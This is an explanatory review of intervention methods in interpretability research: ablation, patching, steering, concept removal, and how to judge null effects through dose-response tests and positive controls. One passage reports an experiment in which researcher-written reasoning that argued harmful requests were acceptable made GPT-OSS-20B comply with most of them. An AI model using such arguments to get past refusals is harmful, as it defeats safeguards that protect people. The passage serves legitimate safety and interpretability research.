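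Recent studies mostly question the use of zero but have not agreed on a replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its zero-ablation experiments with averages. It also lists a newer option, optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) mainly uses mean ablation, with zero ablation as a check, and its scores varied more under zero ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses mean ablation, on the grounds that it leaves out less of the relevant computation than activation patching does, but acknowledges that averages can be unnatural values too.

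### Patching a single path

Overwriting a component's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching sends the new value to only one of them. Since a transformer's components read the sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can change what component B receives from component A by subtracting A's original output a and adding its output a′ from the other run:

new input to B = original input to B − a + a′

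The new value is the same as in ordinary patching, but it travels only along the connection to B, and all other components still receive the original activation a. This helps to distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that affects it through B, which ordinary patching cannot do.

A large model has too many connections to test by hand. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, tests them automatically and removes those whose patching has little effect. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models.

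A faster alternative, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the slope of the outcome y with respect to the activation:

indirect effect ≈ (∂y/∂a) · (a′ − a)

A few runs are enough to estimate, for every component at once, how changing its activation would affect the outcome. The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong for large changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a refined version of this method has the best average score on a recent benchmark of circuit discovery.

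### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task retained 87 percent of the logit difference in their own test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed details of the test and obtained scores above 100 percent and below 0 for the same circuit.

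Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. When they ablated whole components, replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher score than averaging the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies, including those of Vig and Meng, and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

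They then used a tiny transformer with a known algorithm to show why there may be no single correct score. The network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections transmits only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling from another input writes back the same positions, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation erases the positions and the network fails. Both results are correct, but only zero ablation tests whether the network needs to know the positions. Similarly, zero ablation of the John and Mary circuit tests the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, whereas averages over similar sentences test only how it chooses between names.

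Later studies have found the same sensitivity. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of its components. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when every outgoing connection was kept, which is the more common test. Miller and colleagues had found higher scores with individual connections for the John and Mary circuit, so neither test is always more lenient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the activations and 0.75 when averages did.

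Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt.

### From neurons to learned features

Researchers also have to choose which part of the network to change, called the mediator. Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by how little of the network they involve, how little else they affect, how many inputs they explain and how faithfully they reflect the original model. Whole layers are few and quick to search, but each contains many kinds of information. Neurons and attention heads are smaller, but most respond to several unrelated things. Groups of neurons can capture more, but N neurons form 2^N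 − 1 possible groups, too many to test. Sparse autoencoder features are usually easier to interpret, but the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly and the model may not use the features it learns.

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend different mediators for different purposes. Layers, heads or neurons are often enough for locating a behaviour or editing a fact. Learned features are a better starting point for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis. They suggest testing a specific hypothesis with a subspace, a set of directions within an activation that together encode one variable.

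### Editing part of an activation

When Emneby and colleagues swapped birth years along a probe's direction, they edited a one-dimensional subspace. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, finds larger subspaces by training. It learns a rotation of the activation, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from a matched input, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the replacement changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if a subspace encodes whether to carry a one in addition, switching the carry off should change an answer of 21 to 11. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the activation as a whole may change little. Success supports the hypothesis, but the search may also construct a variable that the model does not normally use.

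Concept removal tests whether a model needs a property, such as grammatical gender, by deleting the directions that encode it. For a direction d of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

which sets the component along d to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The activation moves by the size of that component. Iterative nullspace projection, from 2020, fits a probe, removes its direction and repeats until linear probes no longer work. LEACE, from 2023, guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property, though nonlinear traces may remain.

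Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead:

h′ = h + αd

Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a number α, to the original activation. The direction is often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, such as truthful and untruthful statements. The researcher chooses α, which sets how far the activation moves. Steering shows whether a direction can change the model's behaviour, but a change does not establish that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use.

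Researchers now use steering mainly to control models. *PatchBench* (2026), which calls it "activation patching", compares four recent methods (AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, AST and CAST) on models from four companies. For each model, it uses 50 prompts that had produced failures. To check whether steering makes the models worse in other ways, it also tests the steered models on similar prompts and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

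## Why does a null effect show little if the mediator barely changed?

Any of these interventions can have a null effect, meaning that the output stays the same. This can happen because the network does not use the mediator, which is what researchers often conclude, or because the intervention hardly changed the mediator.

An indirect effect needs two links: the new input must change the mediator, and the change in the mediator must change the output. The tiny network with m = 2x and y = x + 3m has both. Removing either one reduces the indirect effect to zero:

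| Network | Change in m when x goes from 1 to 2 | Change in y per unit of m | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2x, y = x + 3m | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| m = 2x, y = x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| m = 2, y = x + 3m | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The second network's output does not depend on m, but the third network's output depends on m as strongly as the original's does. Setting m to 4 would raise the third network's output by 6. A researcher who only copies in the value of m from the changed input measures an effect of zero in both networks and cannot tell them apart.

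Medical statisticians face the same ambiguity. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, consider studies that search through thousands of possible mediators, such as chemical marks on DNA through which air pollution might affect blood clotting. In a linear model, the indirect effect is the product of two coefficients, one for the exposure's effect on the mediator and one for the mediator's effect on the outcome. There is no mediation if the first coefficient is zero, the second is zero, or both are. In one standard test, researchers infer mediation only if the p-values for both coefficients are below a threshold such as 0.05. When both coefficients are zero, this happens by chance only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The test is so strict that it often misses real mediators, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no mediation.

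In a neural network, the first link, from the input to the mediator, is easier to examine because a researcher can record the mediator's value in both runs. This link was weak in the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, because people hardly differ along the least-squares direction. The same problem would arise if a model produced nearly the same latent tokens for every question.

### How the size of the change limits the effect

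Suppose the outcome changes by at most L for each unit of change in the mediator. Then the indirect effect has an upper limit:

|Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))| ≤ L · |M(x′) − M(x)|

For a vector, the last factor is the length of the difference between the two activations. If the mediator has the same value in both runs, the effect is zero no matter how large L is.

Researchers usually don't know L, and run the experiment to find out how strongly the outcome depends on the mediator. Let d be the size of the change in the mediator, and e the smallest change in the outcome that the experiment can detect. A null effect means that the outcome changed by less than e, so the experiment rules out only average slopes of e/d or steeper over the tested change.

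Let e be 0.05. A null effect rules out average slopes above 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 if the intervention changed the mediator by 0.02, and above 0.05/4 = 0.0125 if it changed the mediator by 4. Suppose the mediator typically varies by about 4 between inputs. With a constant slope of 2.4, this variation would change the outcome by about 9.6, but an intervention that changed the mediator by 0.02 would change the outcome by only 0.048, which is below e and would count as a null effect.

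Running more tests lowers e, but slowly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 within a margin of e. At 95 percent confidence, it comes to about 1.84/e², or 738 tests for a margin of 0.05. To make a change of 0.02 as informative as a change of 4 is at that margin, a researcher would have to reduce the margin to 0.00025, which takes about 29.5 million tests. The formula is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible, but enlarging the change clearly takes less effort.

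The detection limit also depends on the outcome measure. A network computes the same logits each time for the same input and intervention, so a researcher can detect a tiny change in a logit on a single prompt. The limit is much higher when the outcome is whether the final answer changes, or when it is an average over prompts on which the effect varies.

A small change can also hide interaction. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is at most the size of the component's change, times the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, times the maximum curvature of the outcome over the region between the runs. Halving both changes cuts this limit to at most a quarter of its original value. Vig and colleagues found little interaction between attention heads and the pronoun, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute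 to the small difference between "she" and "he".

Their own experiments on GPT-2 small support the explanation. If there were no interaction, noising and denoising would rank the attention heads identically. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the John and Mary task, it was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names and 0.509 when they used a prompt that differed more. Vig and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how heads interact under larger changes.

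### Thresholds

Measuring the slope more precisely does not help if the slope is different elsewhere. Suppose that

Y = max(0, M − 3)

and that M is 1 on the original input. Raising M to 1.4 leaves Y at zero, and so would any other value up to 3. Raising M to 5 changes Y by 2.

With a detection limit of 0.05, the first experiment rules out average slopes above 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 between 1 and 1.4. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to the wider range from 1 to 5, where the average slope is 0.5. Attribution patching would also miss the effect, because it uses the slope at the original value, which is zero.

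Thresholds like this are common because many networks contain units that compute exactly max(0, z). Picking the answer with the highest logit creates another threshold. If the correct answer's logit is 4 above the next highest, an intervention that reduces the gap to 1 has a large effect on the logits but doesn't change the answer.

### "Used" and "ignored"

The philosopher James Woodward developed an account of causation that makes clear why positive and null results are not equally informative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, X is a cause of Y overall if there is some value of X such that setting X to it would change Y. In the notation used here:

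- M is used if Y(x, m) ≠ Y(x, m′) for at least one input x and one pair of values m and m′.
- M is ignored if Y(x, m) = Y(x, m′) for every relevant input and every relevant pair of values.

One intervention on the mediator that changes the output is enough to show that the mediator can affect the output. The claim that it cannot is about every possible intervention, so one intervention with no effect is only one case in support of it.

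The word "relevant" is needed because a researcher could disturb the output by setting almost any activation to an enormous value. People who call a mediator "ignored" usually mean that the output does not depend on how the mediator varies in ordinary use.

Even a positive result is good evidence that X affects Y only if the intervention meets Woodward's requirement that it affect Y solely through X. The encyclopedia gives the example of a drug that does nothing by itself. Patients who are given it recover more often, but because receiving treatment has a placebo effect.

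According to Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Woodward has given two different answers to what follows if nobody can intervene on X. His 2003 definition requires that "there be a possible intervention" on X that changes Y, so if no intervention is possible, X is not a cause. In 2008, he held instead that a causal claim has no clear meaning in such a case. Failing to change a mediator M is a more ordinary problem, since an effective intervention may well exist. The later answer is still the better guide, because an experiment that leaves M unchanged does not test whether M matters.

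A mediator can also have no effect on the output, however much a researcher changes it, and still do something in the network. Suppose z = 2x and y = 3z − 6x. Changing x does not change y, because the two routes from x to y cancel exactly. If a researcher holds z fixed, however, raising x by 1 lowers y by 6. On Woodward's account, x is a direct cause of y but not a total cause. "Ignored" can therefore mean that a mediator has no overall effect or that nothing downstream responds to it. Backup components in real networks raise a similar difficulty.

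*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) defines "no effect" for a set of values, which allows claims between those about one value and those about all values. A value has no effect on an event if forcing that value leaves the event's probability unchanged, and a set has no effect if none of its values has one. In the threshold example, the set of values up to 3 has no effect on Y, but the set of values up to 5 does. A researcher who names the set can defend the claim that M is ignored for those values.

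The effect also depends on the input. Park and Zhou point out that adding "Answer in a politically neutral tone" to a prompt may change the response a great deal if the conversation is about politics, and hardly at all otherwise. Someone who tested the instruction only in conversations about recipes might conclude that the model ignores it.

### How far a finite set of tests can go

If every weight that multiplies m is zero, we can tell from the equations alone that no value of m can affect the output. This rarely happens in a trained transformer, where every later layer reads from the residual stream.

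A known limit on the slope can also let a finite number of tests rule out effects above a given size across the whole range. Suppose that a neuron ranges from 0 to 4, that the outcome never changes by more than 1 per unit, and that a researcher tests the neuron at intervals of 0.1, which takes 41 tests. Every untested value lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so their outcomes differ by at most 0.05. If every tested value changes the outcome by less than 0.05, then every value in the range changes it by less than 0.1.

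Testing every value is possible for one neuron and one input, but impossible for larger mediators. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each position. Testing every combination of 41 values for each number would take 41^768 runs, a number with more than 1,200 digits. For most mediators, researchers can only test a sample of the possible values.

In the procedure Asiaee describes, the researcher specifies a distribution of inputs and interventions, samples from it at random, and estimates the average effect with a confidence interval. For example, if 300 random interventions all leave the answer unchanged, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such interventions would change it.

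The conclusion applies only to interventions chosen in the stated way. In one of Asiaee's examples, a researcher swaps a random selection of internal variables between two inputs to test whether a simpler model behaves like the original network. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 tests the match under mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under a much more severe one. Similarly, a million interventions that each change a mediator by 0.02 don't establish what a change of 4 would do. A rate below 1 percent also doesn't rule out rare cases that matter.

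One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so it makes sense to look for counterexamples deliberately. Asiaee's method lets a researcher sample more often where an effect seems likely, then weight those results less so that the average still estimates the original one. It also corrects for stopping early, because a researcher who checks the results after every test and stops when they look convincing needs a wider margin than one who fixes the number of tests in advance. With Asiaee's simplest correction, the margin after 738 tests is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, which more than doubles the range of slopes that a null effect can't rule out.

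### A large change in the wrong respect

Increasing d is not enough if the mediator changes in a way that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a mediator consists of two numbers and the output is three times the first. Changing the second number by 100 has no effect, while changing the first by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. The limit of e/d therefore applies only to the direction in which the researcher moved the mediator.

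*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026), for example, tests models that predict a clinical trial's results from its description in a public registry. The models predict the treatment group's outcome minus the comparison group's, so swapping the two groups in the description should reverse the sign of the prediction.

When the groups in a description were exchanged, Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model, reversed its prediction in 86 percent of 742 comparisons. A simpler model, which Koyun had trained on the registry, did so in only 7 percent. Exchanging the groups reverses the description's meaning for a human reader. But the simpler model represents a text mainly by how often words occur, with little regard to their order, so its representation stays nearly the same after the exchange.

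The 7 percent figure therefore doesn't show whether the simpler model had learned anything about drugs. Even if it had learned that trials mentioning a certain drug tend to report large benefits, it would not respond to the exchange. A test of this would have to use an edit that changes the word counts, such as adding or removing the drug's name.

Koyun trained a second copy of the model without the fields that identify the treatment. This copy removed 30 percent of the squared error of a trivial baseline, while the model that knew the treatment removed 21 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, removed 57 percent with the treatment fields in its prompt and 46 percent without them. Koyun calculated that random variation in the trial results left room for a far larger improvement, so it cannot explain the failure of Koyun's simpler model. Training the second copy gives much better evidence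 that that model gains nothing from the treatment fields than exchanging the groups did.

Even this intervention was incomplete, because a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could guess the class of the missing drug from the remaining text 45 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. A trial's eligibility criteria and its measure of success often imply what kind of drug it tests. Koyun therefore interprets the null result as showing only that the fields added nothing to what the rest of the description already implied.

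### Manipulation checks in experiments on people

Social scientists often include a manipulation check to find out whether a treatment reached participants, such as a question about a text they were meant to read. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalyse an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues in which 2,454 Americans received ten tips for spotting false news and 2,453 received none. All of them then rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 1 to 4.

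The people who received the tips also answered three questions about them. About 82 percent answered any given question correctly on the first attempt, but only 66 percent answered all three correctly. Up to a third of the group may therefore not have taken in the tips, which would dilute the treatment's average effect.

If the tips have no average effect on people who did not take them in, and cannot make anyone less engaged, a simple formula corrects for the dilution:

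effect among engaged people = average effect / share of people engaged

A calculation similar to e/d applies when few participants engage with a treatment. Suppose a study can detect an average effect of 0.05, but only 2 percent of participants engaged with the treatment. A null result then rules out only effects above 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 among those who did. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 4 can't change by more than 3, so the result rules out almost nothing. If 84 percent had engaged, the same null result would rule out effects above about 0.06.

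The checks misclassify some people, because some guess correctly and others understand the tips but misread a question. Nakamura and Imai use the pattern of answers to the three questions to estimate that 83.6 percent of the treated group engaged with the tips, compared with the 66 percent who passed every check. They estimate that the tips improved these engaged people's ability to tell true from false headlines by 0.169 points. Using 66 percent instead would have raised the estimate to about 0.22. Their method assumes that mistakes on one question are unrelated to mistakes on the others among people with the same engagement and background characteristics, such as age and education.

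Dropping everyone who fails an attention check can add bias. People who pass may differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome, and if only the treated group answers the questions, the control group can't be filtered in the same way. Nakamura and Imai also reanalyse an experiment on support for allowing a Ku Klux Klan rally, in which some participants read an article emphasising public safety and others read one emphasising free speech. The safety article reduced support by 36 percentage points among all participants and by 40 points among those who passed all four attention checks. Nakamura and Imai estimate a reduction of 48 points among people who were really paying attention, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

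Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem of mismatched groups by running every prompt both with and without the intervention. If they keep only the prompts on which the mediator changed, they still compare each prompt with itself, although their conclusion then applies only to prompts of that kind. They can also check whether the mediator changed by reading both activations directly instead of using a questionnaire. But they can't tell as easily whether the difference between the activations involves the property they meant to change.

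## How can one check that the mediator changed enough?

After a null effect, a researcher can check how much the mediator changed, whether the new input affected the output at all, whether the edit changed the intended property, and whether the test could have detected an effect. The earlier checks take less work but miss some problems that the later ones can detect.

### The size of the change

The simplest check compares the change in the mediator with how much it varies across ordinary inputs:

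relative change = |M(x′) − M(x)| / standard deviation of M across inputs

If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 4, a change of 0.02 is 0.005 standard deviations and a change of 4 is one. Swapping activations between two randomly chosen inputs typically changes the activation by about 1.4 standard deviations. A much smaller change means that the neuron's activation hardly differs between the two prompts. The standard deviation should be calculated over the kind of inputs that the claim is about.

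When the mediator is a vector, a researcher can compare the length of the change with the usual distance between two activations, but a few coordinates may dominate both. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a single coordinate of the residual stream accounted for 59 percent of the variance in a Qwen model and 32 percent in a Llama model, compared with 1.4 percent in OLMo-3. An edit to such a coordinate could look large without affecting the property of interest. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing these distances reduces the problem.

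The size of an edit along a direction also depends on the activation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether language models use the cause of an answer when they explain it. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a cue, a sentence in which a domain expert favours a particular wrong option. The prompt then gave that option as the model's answer and asked why the model had chosen it. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction v, of length 1, that encodes which option the cue names. One intervention erased the activation's component along v, and another replaced it with its value under a cue naming a different wrong option:

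size of erasure = |h · v|

size of replacement = |(h′ − h) · v|

Eftekharizadeh made the same edits along control directions of length 1, but the resulting changes differed in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacement along the cue direction moved the activation about three times as far as replacement along one type of control direction, and about twelve times as far as replacement along another. Llama-3.2-1B was the only one of four models to pass the study's test for a cue-specific effect, and the larger edit may explain why. The small effects of the control edits are also hard to interpret, because those edits barely changed the activation.

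### The total effect as a gate

If changing the input does not change the output, there is usually no effect to trace through a mediator. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the cue's effect before looking inside the models. The cue named a wrong option. Without the cue, the three main models chose that option about 22 percent of the time, and adding the cue raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points.

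This is the cue's effect on the answer, but the interventions concerned the explanation. A cue could affect one strongly and the other barely, and these three models' explanations mentioned the cue in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases. Eftekharizadeh therefore also measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's first word shifted when the cue named a different option. An intervention's score is the shift it causes in the same direction divided by this natural shift. A score of 1 means the intervention had as much effect as changing the cue. Questions with no natural shift receive no score.

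The total effect can be zero even when the mediator transmits an effect, because the direct and indirect effects can cancel. In the earlier example with z = 2x and y = 3z − 6x, raising x by 1 has an indirect effect of 6 through z and a direct effect of −6, so the total effect is zero.

An intervention's effects can cancel across prompts. If it raises a logit by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero, but the individual effects are widely spread. Logits do not vary between identical runs, so this spread means that the intervention did affect individual prompts.

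### Completeness and selectivity

A large change to the mediator may still leave the intended property unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use validation probes to measure whether the property changed. They train these probes separately from any probe used to make the edit. A validation probe takes an activation and returns a probability for each value of a property, such as singular or plural.

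Completeness measures how close these probabilities come to the intended result. Let P be the probe's probabilities after the edit, and let δ be the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is simply the difference in the probability of one of them. If the edit should switch the property to a new value, the target P\* gives that value a probability of 1:

completeness = 1 − δ(P, P\*)

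If the edit should remove the property, the target gives all k values the same probability:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P, P\*)

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another property. Let Q and Q′ be the probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit, and let m be the largest possible distance from Q:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q′, Q)/m

Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural. If the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit is instead meant to remove grammatical number, and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, which is 0.3 above an even split, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability of an unrelated property falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

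Canby and colleagues take the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), and call it reliability. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun just before the blank, "keys". They balanced the validation data so that the two properties were unrelated, because otherwise a probe for one might partly rely on the other. The table shows each method's final-layer results at the strength where it was most reliable.

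| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based, switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based, switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
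| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods follow an approach from *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023). These methods adjust an activation, within a set distance, until a probe predicts the new value. They also work with nonlinear probes.

No method scored highly on both measures. Making an edit stronger generally raised its completeness, but beyond some point it also lowered the other measure. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

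INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and AlterRep used the same classifiers, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. A score of 0.33 means that after INLP was meant to have removed the property, the validation probe still assigned one of its two values a probability of about 83 percent on average. A null effect after such an edit would be weak evidence that BERT does not use the property.

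Before editing, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time. AlterRep reduced this accuracy to nearly zero at most of the strengths tested, and more complete edits generally lowered it further. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number, but the comparison covers only one model and one task.

### What a validation probe cannot establish

A validation probe shows what can be decoded after an edit, which may differ from what the network uses. Suppose an activation encodes number in two places, and the probe relies on one while later layers rely on the other. Editing only the probe's copy would give a completeness of 1 without changing the output, even though the network uses number.

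Eftekharizadeh's results show that how easily a cue can be decoded can be a poor guide to how much a model uses it. The fitted directions accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation that changing the cue produced in the activations of the three main models. Erasing the component along them moved the first word's probabilities by at most 0.28 percent of the natural shift. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where directions fitted to shuffled cue labels produced 61 to 76 percent as much. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the cue was almost as easy to decode but changed answers less than half as often. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue was "not established", because the explanation might depend on another direction or on a nonlinear encoding.

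Probes can also underestimate completeness. They learn from activations on real English sentences, where every subject is singular or plural, so a probe may give arbitrary predictions once an edit has removed grammatical number from the activations. Canby and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the low scores of INLP and RLACE.

A probe also tests the activation only where the researcher applies it. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's early layers, later layers often recovered them, according to Davies and colleagues. Running validation probes on later layers as well would detect this. Selectivity is similarly limited to the properties that someone thought to test.

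### Dose-response tests

A dose-response test repeats an intervention at several strengths and plots the outcome against the size of the change in the mediator. If the outcome depends on the mediator only above a threshold, as in the earlier example Y = max(0, M − 3), the curve stays flat until the mediator passes that threshold.

Reblitz-Richardson encountered a null effect of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The mediator was this reasoning, and Reblitz-Richardson wrote its opening for the model. When the opening argued that a harmful request was acceptable, the model still refused all seven requests. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 43 percent, so the result was only weak evidence that such reasoning could not reverse a refusal. The model also refused these requests so firmly that a weak argument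 might have had no visible effect. Reblitz-Richardson then tried increasingly strong arguments, and the strongest made the model comply with six out of ten requests, and with five when repeated.

A continuous outcome can show movement before the model's answer changes. In the same experiment, the model's activations moved steadily towards compliance along a direction associated with refusal. But they moved as much along about one in five random directions, so Reblitz-Richardson relied only on the changed answers.

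The outcome can also have a threshold. Eftekharizadeh had the models write their explanations by always choosing the highest-scoring next word, so an edit could alter the text only by changing which word scored highest. A deliberately large edit changed the text, which confirmed that values written at that point could affect it. The much smaller edits in the main experiment rarely did. In Qwen3-1.7B, the effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons, and the proportions were even higher in the larger models.

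The large edit rules out a programming error in which the new value is never written, but it does not show that the smaller edits were strong enough. Eftekharizadeh declined to increase them, arguing that raising the strength until something happens amounts to searching for a result. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a range of strengths in advance and reporting the outcome for each.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, used a kind of dose-response test to find what their own procedure could detect. They were auditing a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' false claims. They compared its effect with those of three sets of random directions, all scaled to disturb predictions on neutral text equally. To calibrate the comparison, they constructed directions with a known alignment t to the gradient, the direction in which a small edit raises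 the behaviour score fastest:

| Alignment t | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the score | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.42 | 3.94 | 4.27 |
| Detected | no | no | no | no | yes |

A level counted as detected only if at least three quarters of its directions had a larger effect than 95 percent of the random directions in each set. The real steering vector had an alignment of 0.15 and an effect of 4.23. The procedure could therefore miss constructed directions about as well aligned as the real vector, so a negative result from it would be weak evidence that a steering vector has no specific effect.

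One set of random directions was an especially strong baseline. Luo and colleagues built it from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector but randomly reversed some pairs, and a quarter of the resulting directions still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector.

### Positive controls

A positive control applies the test to a case in which an effect should exist. Luo and colleagues' full test required a steering vector to beat all three random sets, both on average and on the prompts that responded least. The vector against sycophancy failed, beating only two sets on average and none on the least responsive prompts.

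A test this strict might be impossible to pass, so Luo and colleagues also tried vectors that make a model continue English text in French. These passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paper presents this result first, although the experiment came after the main audit and used 512 test items instead of 128, a different layer of Qwen and a modified third set of random directions. The result shows that vectors can pass this type of test, but not that the original test would have detected a modest effect.

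Reblitz-Richardson describes a positive control that failed. The test measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace defined by three moral concepts, to find out whether a model's decision to refuse is represented in moral terms. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last position before the reply, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557, which was the 95th percentile for random directions. A low score for the refusal direction therefore could not show that refusal was unrelated to morality.

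The cause was that activations at this position vary along few independent directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures their effective number with the participation ratio, where each λ is the variance along one principal axis:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimension was 14.7 at this position and at least 40 at the words of the request. In a space as small as 14.7 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace captures a large part of a random direction, which typically scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45. The moral directions scored about the same.

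A control can also fail because its own manipulation goes wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines sparse autoencoder features that are active mainly before a particular word. It removes each feature from the activation and checks whether predictions of that word worsen more than other predictions. This happened for 45 percent of 405 features, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were similarly active but associated with other words.

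To check whether the test was missing real effects, the researchers removed the direction that should raise the word's logit fastest. Removing it should have harmed predictions of that word most.

| Model and layer | Control had the wrong sign | Test detected the control |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 93% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 19% | 55% |

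A positive control also needs its own manipulation check. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing the direction harmed other predictions more than those of the intended word in 93 percent of cases, so the researchers relied on the control only in Pythia-160M. Without checking the sign, they might have concluded that the test could detect almost nothing at that layer of the larger model. But the test found specific effects for 42 percent of the autoencoder features there, which suggests that the control was at fault.

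The study also tried adding features where they were normally inactive. Of the 222 features whose removal had shown no specific effect, 100 had an effect when added. This intervention had no matched controls, so some of these effects may be unspecific, but the result suggests that a null effect of removal does not show that a feature is unimportant.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect turns a test's sensitivity into a number. For an average over n prompts, it is approximately

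MDE ≈ 2.8 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the individual measurements. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Dividing the MDE by the total effect shows how small a share of it the experiment could reliably find. Together with the size of the change in the mediator, it also determines how strong a dependence a null effect can rule out.

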